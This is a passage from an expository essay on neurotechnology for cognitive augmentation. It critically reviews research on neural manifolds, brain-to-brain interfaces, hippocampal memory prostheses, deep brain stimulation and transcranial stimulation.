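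This matters for the idea that the brain will learn any connection, because a decoder with randomly chosen weights would mostly measure combinations of activity that the monkey seldom produced. By a rough calculation, with 90 channels and ten natural patterns, on average only 10/90, or one ninth, of the weights' squared length would lie inside the manifold. An engineer can avoid the problem by recording the natural patterns first and building the decoder around them. This requires no theory of the circuit, but the brain must already produce useful patterns.

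Sadtler and colleagues say they cannot determine the motor cortex's true number of patterns, which may depend on the task and the animal's skill, so the number ten should not be taken as a property of the motor cortex. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* raises the possibility that experiments find few patterns because the tasks are simple. Moving a cursor to eight targets may not require many. But simple tasks alone would not explain why monkeys failed to produce the new combinations when they would have been rewarded for doing so.

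Two later studies suggest that the brain's existing wiring, shaped by what it has already learned, makes some further learning easy and some hard. The Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) describes a follow-up study in which monkeys, over a few hours, reused patterns of neural activity they already had. *Learning constrains further learning, neuroscientists find* (2019) describes how Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar of KTH, a university in Stockholm, simulated networks of spiking neurons to see what learning would require. They showed that a network can easily rearrange its basic patterns to form new ones inside the manifold.

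### What longer practice adds

A few hours may be too short a test. Sadtler and colleagues expected that several days of practice might help with changes outside the manifold, and in 2019 researchers from the same group reported that it did. Their monkeys began to produce patterns of activity that the researchers had not seen before, and those patterns gave the monkeys better control of the cursor. In the example with two neurons, a monkey would have learned to raise A without also raising B.

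This revises the earlier conclusion that the brain cannot learn such decoders, since it did learn the ones in that experiment, though slowly. It does not show that enough practice would make every pattern possible. The monkeys still had a visible cursor, a clear target and a reward for each success, so they could make hundreds of attempts a day and see the result of each.

Learning a new skill need not erase an old one. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) had monkeys learn a new decoder and then return to a familiar one. Afterward, the monkeys' neural activity was still better suited to the new decoder than it had been before they learned it, and they were no worse at the familiar task. The researchers compare this to a skier who takes up snowboarding and goes back to skis with some trace of the new skill. An implant that took years to adapt to would be far less attractive if each new ability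 weakened an old one.

Evidence from people is more limited. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) reports that patterns in scalp EEG changed as volunteers learned to control an interface. Scalp recordings cannot show whether individual neurons began to fire in new combinations.

*Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports a more practical result from T18, a man with tetraplegia in the BrainGate implant trial, who typed by attempting finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. With practice, his speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, or about 22 words a minute. The researchers recalibrated the decoder each day but kept its basic design, and its accuracy stayed about the same, so most of the extra speed probably came from him. The motor cortex is already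 organised to produce finger movements, so his progress is more like a typist getting faster than a brain learning an unfamiliar kind of signal.

The decoder could also adapt to the brain. In simulations reported in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, networks recovered better from outside changes when the decoder kept updating its estimate of their natural patterns. The paper proposes testing this with a working BCI. If the prediction holds, a decoder that tracks the brain's changing patterns could shorten training, but it would do so by reducing how much the brain has to adapt.

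### Connecting one brain to another

An artificial code may be unnecessary if the signals come from another brain, which is part of the appeal of proposals to link people for joint thinking. *When “I” becomes “We”*, an article on the ethics of such links, describes how Pais-Vieira and colleagues connected rats in Nicolelis's laboratory in 2013. One rat, the encoder, saw a light above one of two levers and pressed that lever. A computer converted activity from the encoder's motor cortex into electrical pulses delivered to the motor cortex of a second rat, the decoder, which had no other clue to the right lever.

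The decoder rats chose at chance without the link and did significantly better with it. The encoder got an extra reward whenever its partner chose correctly, which gave it a reason to produce clear signals. The team got similar results when the rats had to distinguish a wide gap from a narrow one, and also linked a rat in North Carolina to one in Brazil over the internet.

A choice between two equally likely levers contains one bit. If the decoder rat chooses correctly with probability p, and mistakes are equally likely in both directions, its choice reflects this much of it:

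information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 70 per cent accuracy, for example, each choice conveys only about 0.12 bits. The internet connection made the experiment more striking but did not increase the information conveyed.

Researchers have linked people's brains without surgery by using scalp recording and magnetic pulses. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014), one person imagined a hand movement to act in a computer game. EEG detected this, and a magnetic pulse over a second person's motor cortex triggered the required hand movement. The signal only triggered that movement, so the receiver had nothing to interpret.

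*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) introduced a system of the same name that linked three people. Hildt (2019) explains in *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* that two senders each decided whether a block in a game like Tetris should rotate. EEG picked up their decisions, and magnetic pulses passed them to a receiver. Each decision was a yes or a no, so the two senders could contribute at most two bits each time they both answered. The senders had already done the thinking that the task required. They could have sent the same answers with two lamps, or explained their reasons as well by speaking.

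Critics have pointed to the gap between these experiments and shared thought. A systematic review, *Direct Communication Between Brains*, notes that even the more complex applications transfer only binary information. *What will this do to me and my brain?* says that an earlier link, in which a person made an anaesthetised rat's tail move, amounted to an "on–off" trigger. Hildt is more concerned with the ethics of connecting people, including autonomy and informed consent. Those concerns would become more pressing if the links carried more information.

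One experiment came closer to transferring something the receiver had not learned. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* reports that Deadwyler and colleagues recorded activity from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, while donor rats did short-term memory tasks. They then used the recordings to stimulate untrained rats, which performed better as a result. This is more interesting than sending a yes or no, but the donors and receivers did the same narrow kind of task, so it does not show that a rat can receive a general skill, let alone an idea its own brain cannot represent.

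### From simple signals to abstract thought

The infrared rats and the monkeys trained with vision are good evidence for a limited version of the learning premise, that an adult brain can use a new signal even when nobody knows exactly how the neurons around the electrodes process it. The designers had to know roughly where to put the current and choose a signal that changed in a regular way with something in the world, and the animals learned to use it, sometimes in days.

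But the signals all stood for things the animals could already understand. A rat does not need a new concept to learn that water lies in the direction of the strongest pulses, and a monkey already knows how to reach. A person receiving signals about an unfamiliar mathematical relation would have to learn both the relation and how the signals encode it.

Sadtler and colleagues speculate that combining existing ideas might require new patterns inside the manifold of the relevant brain areas, while forming a fundamentally new idea might require patterns outside it. If so, forming new ideas, the kind of thinking that people most want to improve, could be the slowest for a brain to learn. However, the experiment recorded only a small part of the motor cortex, and moving a cursor is not a measure of originality.

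A more immediate obstacle is the lack of quick, clear feedback. Every animal that learned to use a new channel got frequent, clear evidence of whether it had understood the signal. A scientist may wait months to discover whether an idea was good, and even then may not know which part of her thinking to credit. She could train on puzzles that quickly show whether she was right, but she might then learn a trick that works only on those puzzles.

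A rat trained with an infrared sensor keeps only some practice at finding water once the sensor is removed. A more relevant animal experiment would use the implant to signal an abstract relation, such as whether two objects match in number, and then test the animal on new kinds of problem with the current switched off. If it solved them faster than animals taught the same lessons through sight or sound, the implant would have improved the animal's thinking rather than supplied the answer.

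## Implants meant to improve memory

The rat implant that Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* came from a research programme that has since tested its method in people. The method is meant to help the brain store new memories, which is part of thinking, whereas a speech decoder only conveys a thought that someone has already had. The implant relies on an input-output model, so if it works, engineers can improve at least one mental ability without being able to explain it.

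### Predicting one part of the hippocampus from another

The hippocampus quickly turns new experiences into memories. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes the roles of two of its regions, CA3 and CA1. CA3 links the parts of an experience and can complete a familiar pattern from a fragment. It sends signals to CA1, which combines them with input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and passes the result to other areas. If signalling from CA3 to CA1 fails, the brain may not store the experience properly.

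Theodore Berger and Dong Song, biomedical engineers at the University of Southern California, worked with neuroscientists at Wake Forest to build a bypass for this step. They record neurons in both regions during a memory task, then fit a model that uses the recent spikes in CA3 to predict when each CA1 neuron will fire. In simplified form, the model calculates this sum for a CA1 neuron:

u(t) = Σᵢ Σ_τ kᵢ(τ) xᵢ(t − τ) + effects of pairs of spikes + effects of the neuron's own recent spikes + noise

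Here xᵢ(t − τ) is 1 if CA3 neuron i fired τ milliseconds ago and 0 otherwise, and kᵢ(τ) is the weight of such a spike. The model predicts that the CA1 neuron will fire whenever u(t) passes a threshold. It includes terms for pairs of spikes because two spikes close together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Once the model works, a computer can read the activity in CA3, calculate the CA1 pattern that normally goes with successful memory, and deliver that pattern to CA1 as pulses of current.

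This method doesn't need the kind of equation for cognition that Schwartz asked for. The model predicts the firing of CA1 neurons, and the subject's score on the task shows which recordings come from successful attempts. In *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, Song, Harway and colleagues (2014) added a second model that identifies from the spikes which event the animal is remembering. They wanted to explain how the rest of the brain could interpret a computer-generated pattern.

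In 2011, Berger and his colleagues tested the method in rats that had to remember which of two levers they had just pressed. Pulses in the model's pattern improved the performance of normal rats and helped rats recover when the team had impaired their hippocampus with a drug. In later work with monkeys, the gains built up over many sessions.

In normal rats, the implant improved memory beyond its normal level, though only on a very simple task. Discover's *Brain Implant Restores Memories in Rats by Recording & Playing Them Back* pointed out two obstacles to doing the same in patients. Human memories are far more detailed than a choice of lever, and someone with severe memory loss may no longer produce a pattern of brain activity strong enough to record.

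### The first patients

Surgeons sometimes put electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Some of these patients volunteer for memory experiments while the electrodes are in place. Wicks, Witcher and colleagues reported early results from three of them in *Improvement in Delayed Recognition Using a Novel Neural Prosthesis for the Human Hippocampus*. As each patient looked at an image, the electrodes delivered a pattern of stimulation generated by a model, a random pattern or no stimulation. When shown the images again 30 to 50 minutes later, the patients recognised significantly more of those that had come with the model's pattern.

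Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) reported larger tests in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. According to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), eight patients took part. In one test, they saw a simple image, such as a block of colour, and a little later had to pick it out from four or five. Stimulation improved their performance by 37 per cent. In the other, they had to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes after first seeing them, and stimulation improved their performance by 35 per cent. These gains are relative, so a 35 per cent improvement would take a patient from 60 correct answers in 100 to about 81.

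*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) breaks down the results of 25 patients from the same pool. Clinicians had assessed each patient's memory before surgery. The table shows how often 11 patients who received patterns from the CA3-to-CA1 model later recognised the images.

| Patients | Number | No stimulation | Random pattern | Model's pattern |
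|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired memory | 5 | 54.9% | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Normal memory, no head injury | 3 | 68.6% | 67.0% | 91.8% |
| Normal memory, serious head injury | 3 | 85.5% | 79.5% | 84.7% |

Scores were lower with the random pattern, which served as a control, than with no stimulation, so the benefit must depend on when and where the pulses arrive rather than on current alone. In patients with impaired memory, the implant restored performance to near normal. They scored 73.1 per cent with the model's pattern, while the six patients with normal memory averaged 77.1 per cent without stimulation.

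The patients with normal memory are more relevant to augmentation. Their average rose from 77.1 to 88.2 per cent, but the whole gain came from the three people who started at 68.6 per cent. The three who started at 85.5 per cent did not improve. They may have had too little room to improve, or the other three may have scored low by chance on the trials without stimulation, and six people are too few to tell which.

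### Fixed patterns for kinds of memory

The CA3-to-CA1 model does not take into account what the patient is trying to remember. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall of stimulus features*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen particular kinds of memory. They recorded brain activity in 14 patients who were looking at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient, a program computed a fixed pattern of activity for each category, leaving out activity common to the categories. The patients then looked at new pictures while the electrodes delivered the pattern for the right category, the pattern for a wrong one, or nothing.

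The researchers tested the patients' memory 15 to 75 minutes later and analysed 67 combinations of patient and category. The right pattern significantly improved memory in 9 combinations and worsened it in 5. The wrong pattern improved it in 7 and worsened it in 9. The difference between nine improvements and seven could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the patterns carried information specific to animals or tools. Roeder and colleagues say the patterns were less specific than they had intended.

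Each comparison also rested on very few pictures. For a given category, a patient saw on average about seven with the right pattern and ten or eleven without stimulation. The researchers estimate their statistical power at about 10 per cent, so they would usually have missed a real effect. Across all categories, three patients did better with the right pattern and four did worse.

The improvements were concentrated in people with poor memories. Among patients who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of the six with impaired memory improved in at least one category, while none of the four with intact memory did.

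Fixed patterns look more successful in the 2022 paper, but Roeder and colleagues left out the pictures of buildings because stimulation had always lowered scores on them. They suggest that the category, which ranged from houses to bridges, was too broad. That is plausible, but dropping a category after seeing its poor results raises the average.

### Stimulating only when memory is about to fail

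In a second method, a computer tries to detect when the brain is storing information badly and stimulates it only then, without trying to reproduce the pattern of a memory. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues tested this in 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on or in the brain (*Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, 2018). The patients studied lists of 12 words, did arithmetic as a distraction, and then recalled as many words as they could.

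Over at least three sessions without stimulation, the researchers measured the strength of brain activity at frequencies from 3 to 180 hertz while the patient studied each word. They then fitted a classifier of this form:

probability of recall = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …))

Each f is the strength of one frequency at one electrode, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. As with the hippocampal prosthesis, the program learned from a clear outcome, whether or not the patient later recalled the word. In later sessions, the device delivered half a second of current whenever the calculated probability fell below 0.5.

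The classifier was not very accurate. Given a word that a patient later recalled and one that she forgot, it would assign the recalled word a higher probability of recall about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The device must therefore have stimulated at many wrong moments. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the chance of recalling a word by 15 per cent compared with similar words that patients studied without stimulation. The result was statistically significant, though not by much. Stimulating other areas did not help.

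The gain was small in everyday terms. In the earlier sessions, the patients who received lateral temporal stimulation had recalled 26 per cent of the words, or about three from each list. A 15 per cent improvement would add about half a word per list if it applied to every word, but the device stimulated during only about half of the words.

A better classifier would help, but the method has a built-in limit. Suppose a person stores a fraction g of the words in a good state and the rest in a poor one:

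recall = g × p_good + (1 − g) × p_poor

Suppose a patient recalls 32 per cent of words when her brain is in a good state for memory and 20 per cent when it is in a poor one. If the two states are equally common, her average is 26 per cent. A device that turned every poor state into a good one would raise her average to 32 per cent. To raise it further, the device would have to produce a state better than her usual good one, and its classifier has no examples of such a state.

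Michael Kahana, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, led this research. He and his colleagues later tried the method in epilepsy patients who had had a moderate or severe brain injury, and reported in 2023 that these patients recalled 19 per cent more on lists with stimulation than on lists without it. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* describes a test in 47 patients. Stimulation improved their memory when the electrodes lay near white matter, the bundles of axons that connect distant parts of the brain. The improvement was largest when the site also had strong functional links to the brain's memory network.

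*Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation on Memory* (2026) covers 50 epilepsy patients. A classifier timed the stimulation in 39 sessions, and in 22 others it came at random moments. Classifier-timed stimulation of the left lateral temporal cortex again improved recall. The random sessions help test whether the classifier is necessary. Ezzyat and colleagues' results alone could not show this, because they had mainly compared stimulation with no stimulation and with stimulation elsewhere.

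### Why simpler stimulation gave conflicting results

Stimulation without any model has both improved and damaged memory. In 2012, Suthana and colleagues stimulated the entorhinal cortex of a few epilepsy patients while they learned the locations of landmarks in a virtual town. The patients later reached these landmarks faster, and by shorter routes, than landmarks they had learned without stimulation. In 2016, Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the entorhinal region and the hippocampus during spatial and verbal tasks. Both kinds of memory got worse, as Neuroscience News reported in *Deep Brain Stimulation May Not Boost Memory*. In 2024, Roeder and colleagues put the loss at 20 to 50 per cent.

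Both teams used about 50 pulses a second, so the frequency alone cannot explain the disagreement, but the exact position of the electrodes might. In *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity*, patients studied portraits and then had to tell them apart from portraits of similar-looking people. Stimulating the right entorhinal area helped, but not when the electrode was in grey matter, where the cell bodies are. This agrees with the later finding about white matter in the lateral temporal cortex. Two electrodes a few millimetres apart could therefore have different effects, even if a paper labels both "entorhinal".

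That experiment also used a different rhythm, called theta bursts, in which short groups of pulses repeat several times a second to imitate a natural rhythm in the hippocampus. In animals, such bursts strengthen the connections between neurons. Recordings in people show that the hippocampus responds differently to input at the peak and the trough of the theta rhythm, so a steady train of pulses arrives at both favourable and unfavourable moments. The hippocampal prosthesis never sends more than 20 pulses a second through one channel. Roeder and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this may be one reason it does not cause the harm that Jacobs and colleagues found.

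The state of the brain also matters. In *Direct brain stimulation modulates encoding states and memory performance in humans* (2017), Ezzyat and his colleagues predicted that a pulse's effect would depend on how well the brain was storing information when it arrived. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, the proceedings of a meeting on deep brain stimulation, reports that the effect reversed when the brain was already storing information well. Kahana told Remaly, writing for the medical news site MDedge, that stimulating in periods of good function "was likely to make memory worse". A device that stimulates throughout a task would then help some memories and harm others, and its average effect would depend on the proportion of each.

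The result can also depend on the memory task. In ten epilepsy patients, stimulating the hippocampus improved memory for pairs of words but impaired memory for single items. Patients with poorer cognitive function improved much more. Chance probably explains some of the remaining disagreement between studies, because many had few participants.

These explanations are compatible, and researchers have not yet established how much each contributes. *Neuroprosthetics*, a 2023 review, concludes that the method of Ezzyat and colleagues improved retrieval more consistently than stimulation that ignored the brain's activity. Knowing which part of the brain supports memory was enough for surgeons to choose where to stimulate, but engineers also needed a model of the individual patient's brain activity to predict whether stimulation would help or harm.

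### Short tests in people with epilepsy

All of these experiments tested people with epilepsy whose surgeons had chosen where to put the electrodes for medical reasons. Epilepsy often affects the same tissue the experiments study. In 8 of the 14 patients in Roeder and colleagues' 2024 paper, the seizures started in one or both hippocampi. The patients in the 2022 paper did their first session two days after surgery, and at both sessions they were taking at least a partial dose of anti-seizure drugs, which can slow thinking. Their scores without stimulation may therefore have been lower than their own usual level and lower than a healthy person's.

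The tests were also short. A person who recognises more photographs an hour after seeing them has better memory in a useful sense, but might not remember more of a lecture a month later. Roeder and colleagues mention preliminary signs that a benefit can last 24 hours. Nobody in these experiments took a device home, so they don't show whether the benefit would grow or fade over years, or whether remembering more would interfere with something else.

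Most of the human evidence for the hippocampal prosthesis comes from one group of collaborators, whose studies used overlapping sets of patients. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded both their work and Kahana's through its Restoring Active Memory programme. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics*, a 2026 review, says that the gains of 35 to 37 per cent came from small groups of patients and calls for larger trials. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, from the same year, calls current approaches "still largely exploratory".

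### What an input-output model can and cannot add

The designers of the hippocampal prosthesis knew that CA3 sends signals to CA1 and could recognise the two regions from their position and activity, but they did not know how a pattern in CA1 represents a photograph. Kahana's team needed to know even less. Its classifier used activity from all over the brain, and the team chose to stimulate the lateral temporal cortex mostly because earlier experiments there had looked promising. Both methods therefore support the argument that a full model of the brain is unnecessary, at least for a modest improvement in one kind of memory.

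Unlike the infrared rats, patients did not have to practise with the stimulation, because the computer did the learning. The stimulation affected their memory in the first session. In Physics World's *Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*, Brent Roeder said that most interfaces rely on the brain to work out what to do with their signals, while his team is trying "to match what the brain is doing". Matching the brain's activity avoids the slow learning that makes an unfamiliar code hard to use, but the computer can only match what the brain already produces.

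It remains unclear what the stimulation does to a memory. *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface*, another 2026 review, points out that a pattern which accompanies good memory need not cause it, and that testing this requires producing the pattern and seeing whether memory changes. The hippocampal experiments did this, and the poor results with random pulses suggest that the pattern matters. But the experiments have not shown that the pulses write a particular memory into the brain. In their 2024 paper, Roeder and colleagues leave open whether stimulation writes a code or reinforces an existing one, and the weak difference between right and wrong categories fits a more general boost. They also plan to test whether one patient's patterns would work in another, as Deadwyler's team had attempted with rats.

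Most of these patients were recovering memory function that a healthy person already has. The best human evidence for augmentation is the three patients with normal memory and no head injury, whose scores rose from 68.6 to 91.8 per cent. But the three others with normal memory did not improve, and the four with intact memory gained nothing from fixed patterns on both sides of the brain. Few surgeons would implant electrodes in a healthy brain to help someone remember an extra half a word per list, and no one has tested either method in people without a neurological disorder.

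A reliable version would still be useful, because a student with fewer memory lapses would learn more from the same hours of study. It would not give her a kind of memory she had never had, because the program learns from her own successes. Extending the hippocampal method to reasoning would be harder. Engineers would need to find two connected regions where activity in the first predicts activity in the second, and where correcting the second makes a person reason better. They knew where to look for memory because of a century of work on the hippocampus, but nobody knows whether such a pair of regions exists for reasoning in general.

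## Stimulation for attention, control and learning

Engineers could try to strengthen something that reasoning depends on, such as alertness or sustained attention, without knowing which circuit does the reasoning. A modest gain might help with many kinds of thinking. The most direct test of this approach with an implant has been in people with brain injuries.

### A thalamic implant after brain injury

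Deep brain stimulation (DBS), best known as a treatment for Parkinson's, sends pulses from a generator in the chest to electrodes deep in the brain. *Thalamic deep brain stimulation in traumatic brain injury* (Schiff, Giacino and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of DBS in people who still had trouble concentrating years after a moderate or severe injury. The researchers targeted the central lateral nucleus, a part of the thalamus that connects with much of the cortex and helps keep it active during demanding tasks. Because its connections reach so widely, damage almost anywhere in the brain can weaken it. In *Brain implants revive cognitive abilities long after traumatic brain injury* (Bai and Erickson, 2023), the surgeon, Jaimie Henderson, said the pathways in these patients were largely intact, but it was as if "the lights had been dimmed".

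The team built a computer model of each patient's brain to choose the electrode positions and current strength, since an error of a few millimetres would miss the effective zone. Six people received implants, and one left the trial after a scalp infection. The other five, aged 22 to 60, spent two weeks trying out settings and then 90 days with the device on for 12 hours a day.

The main measure was part B of the Trail Making Test, in which the patient draws a line through scattered circles as fast as possible, alternating between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B and so on). This requires speed and the ability to switch between two sequences. The team had set a benchmark of a 10 per cent cut in completion time. All five patients beat it, with an average cut of 32 per cent. Martinez-Nunez, Rozell and colleagues (2025) give the individual results in *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain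 stimulation think tank*. The adjusted scores compare each patient with people of similar background, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Patient | Seconds before surgery | Seconds after treatment | Change | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 130 | −15% | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 172 | 83 | −52% | 33 | 50 |
| 4 | 39 | 29 | −26% | 62 | 71 |
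| 5 | 43 | 32 | −24% | 62 | 71 |
| 6 | 167 | 96 | −42% | 22 | 35 |

To check that the current was responsible, the team planned to switch off half of the devices at random without telling the patients which. Two patients refused. Of the other three, one had the device switched off, and after three weeks that person was 34 per cent slower. The refusals suggest that the patients valued the device, but they meant that only one patient was tested with it off. Practice and high expectations could account for some of the average gain.

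Exercise may do as much as the implant. Pérez López, Coll-Andreu and colleagues (2024), in *Aerobic exercise and cognitive function in chronic severe traumatic brain injury survivors*, added supervised exercise three times a week to the usual rehabilitation of six patients. After 17 to 20 weeks, five had improved by more than 10 per cent on the same test, and the average time had fallen from 344 seconds to 244. The average had not improved in the 20 weeks before the exercise began, so practice is a less likely explanation. But the average time kept falling after the exercise ended, to 208 seconds, which suggests something else was also helping. These patients also started out much slower than those with implants, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

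After the thalamic trial, Remaly reported that the investigators were looking for money for a larger one. A later paper, *Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation* (Choi, Levine and colleagues, 2026), covers the same five people. In each session, they made 36 attempts to recall an event from a given period of their lives, with 15 seconds for each. The average number of successes rose from about 12 before treatment to 16 during it. Patient 1 went from 21 to 34, although her adjusted score on the Trail Making Test had not changed. The researchers relied on the patients' word that the memories were accurate. The study had no sham (pretend) stimulation for comparison, but healthy people who took a related memory interview three times did not improve.

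### Gains above the normal range

Patients 4 and 5 are the most interesting for augmentation, because they were already well above average on the Trail Making Test before surgery. If scores are normally distributed, these two patients rose from about the 88th percentile to the 98th. Patient 1's score of 34 memories out of 36 (94 per cent) also exceeds the group averages of 40 to 84 per cent that Choi and colleagues cite for healthy people on similar tasks.

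These results do not show that the implant would help a healthy person. Patients could join the trial only if they had not returned to their earlier level of work or study, so a high score on one timed test missed part of their disability. Patients 4 and 5 may have been even faster before their injuries. Four patients were also tested on how much of a recollection concerned the specific event, and they moved towards the healthy average of 73 per cent without reaching it.

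Animal experiments offer some support for an effect in uninjured brains. *Selective activation of central thalamic fiber pathway facilitates behavioral performance* reports that healthy monkeys did better on tasks that combined vision and movement when researchers stimulated the fibre tract targeted in the human trial. Stimulating a neighbouring pathway did not help. In an earlier experiment that Choi and colleagues describe, stimulation reversed the decline in monkeys' attention as they grew tired. A device that did the same for a tired surgeon or pilot would be useful augmentation, but it might not help a well-rested person with a hard problem.

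### Electrical noise during mathematics practice

Researchers can test healthy people more easily by passing weak current through the scalp. In *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) did this with 72 healthy adults, aged 18 to 30, who were learning arithmetic. They randomly assigned 24 people to each of three groups. One group received rapidly varying current, a form of electrical noise, over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that is active when people hold and manipulate information. A second group received it over the parietal cortex, further back, and the third received sham stimulation. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was getting real current.

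Participants practised for 30 minutes on each of five days, solving some problems with a new algorithm and memorising the answers to others. Noise over the prefrontal cortex made people faster at the algorithm but not at recalling memorised answers. Noise over the parietal cortex had no reliable effect on either. The researchers measured speed on correct answers only, because earlier work had led them to expect a change in speed rather than accuracy.

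The size of the benefit depends on the day. For problems solved with the algorithm, the researchers' statistical model gives these average times in milliseconds:

sham: time = 3,153 − 297 × day

prefrontal noise: time = 2,617 − 214 × day

The stimulated group was about 0.45 seconds faster on day 1 but only 0.12 seconds faster on day 5. That looks more like an initial advantage than faster learning, although the difference between the groups' rates of improvement fell just short of statistical significance. The sham group also had more room to improve.

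Brain scans taken before the training helped to predict who would benefit from stimulation. In the sham group, people learned the algorithm better if activity in their frontal and parietal areas tended to rise and fall together at rest. With prefrontal noise stimulation, people with a weaker link between these areas did as well as the others or better, while those with a strong link gained little.

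One explanation is that noise can help a weak signal. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and a useful signal brings it only to 8. Noise that varies between −3 and 3 will sometimes carry the input over the threshold. If the signal already brings the input to 11, the neuron fires without noise, and adding noise will sometimes stop it from firing. This would fit the pattern of who benefited. However, Zacharopoulos and colleagues had expected the stimulation to alter levels of glutamate, which excites neurons, and GABA, which inhibits them, and it did not reliably do so.

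Prefrontal noise may have left some participants worse off. Among people whose GABA fell over the five days while the link between their frontal and parietal areas grew stronger, those who received the noise did worse than those who received the sham. Because this pattern depends on changes during the training, a scan beforehand could not identify the people at risk. The pattern also comes from splitting groups of 24 by two measurements, so it needs confirmation in a larger sample.

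### The wider record of scalp stimulation

More researchers have used direct current, which is steady rather than noisy. *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation* collected 354 outcomes from 67 papers, all on working memory in healthy volunteers after a single session. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The papers averaged about five outcomes each. If stimulation did nothing and the five outcomes were independent, a paper would still have about a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding at least one "significant" result.

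Pooling studies in a meta-analysis reduces the role of luck, but only if researchers also publish their failures. In *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research*, Alsalti, Hussey and colleagues (2026) recalculated three meta-analyses on direct-current brain stimulation and motor learning and reproduced the pooled effects. This confirms the arithmetic, but the pooled effects would still be biased if failed studies went unpublished.

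Meta-analyses can also disagree, as two on transcranial direct current stimulation for ADHD do. *Noninvasive Brain Stimulation for Improving Cognitive Deficits and Clinical Symptoms* found that it improved working memory, attention and self-control. *The efficacy and safety of transcranial direct current stimulation* found no significant overall effect on working memory or self-control. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) began *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* by stating that the added value of stimulation for healthy people "remains unclear".

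Individual findings have also failed to replicate. An earlier experiment with the same arithmetic tasks found that electrical noise helped people learn memorised answers, but Zacharopoulos and colleagues did not replicate this. They suggest that the effect is less robust for easy tasks.

Nobody has convincingly shown that scalp stimulation raises general intelligence. Psychologists infer general intelligence from performance across many kinds of problem, so getting faster at one algorithm is weak evidence that it has risen. Zacharopoulos and colleagues also tested working memory and related abilities before and after the five days, and found no evidence that stimulation had changed them. They suspect stimulation mainly helped people sustain attention.

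### Lost words after Parkinson's surgery

Later research supports Bostrom's point that patients with Parkinson's implants may lose verbal fluency, the ability to quickly list words of a given kind, such as animals or words beginning with a certain letter. *Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease* cites meta-analyses that put the loss at about half a standard deviation, enough to move an average patient to about the 31st percentile of the group. *Comparative effects of deep brain stimulation in subthalamic nucleus and globus pallidus* found a decline in nearly every study it reviewed, for both of the brain areas usually stimulated in Parkinson's.

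The current may not be the main cause of the decline in verbal fluency. According to *Animal fluency in people with Parkinson's disease*, patients produce the same number of words with the device on or off, which suggests that the cause is damage from the surgery or changes in medication. But where the current goes seems to matter too. *N-of-1 tissue activation modeling reveals regional subthalamic stimulation predicting verbal fluency decline*, a study of 40 patients, found that those whose stimulation spread further into the upper part of the left subthalamic nucleus lost more fluency on the letter task. In *Antero‐Lateral Subthalamic Nucleus Theta Stimulation Improves Verbal Fluency in Parkinson's Disease*, Schoenwald, Bahners and colleagues (2025) report that slower pulses in another part of the nucleus improved fluency. Evidence of decline in memory and other mental abilities is inconclusive.

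Stimulation elsewhere can instead improve word-finding. Gina Arata, a patient in the thalamic trial, could name many fruits and vegetables with her device on and none when a researcher turned it off. But when current reached regions just below the target in the thalamus, patients slurred their speech or got stuck repeating themselves until the current stopped.

It may be reasonable for a patient who can barely walk to accept some loss of fluency, but a healthy person who wanted to think better would be risking the abilities she hoped to improve.

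### A treatment without an agreed explanation

Deep brain stimulation is the strongest example of a brain implant that worked before anyone could fully explain it. Martinez-Nunez and colleagues estimate that surgeons have implanted 300,000 devices. *Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms and Innovative Neurostimulation Treatments* lists Parkinson's disease, essential tremor, obsessive-compulsive disorder and some severe epilepsy among the approved uses of deep brain stimulation.

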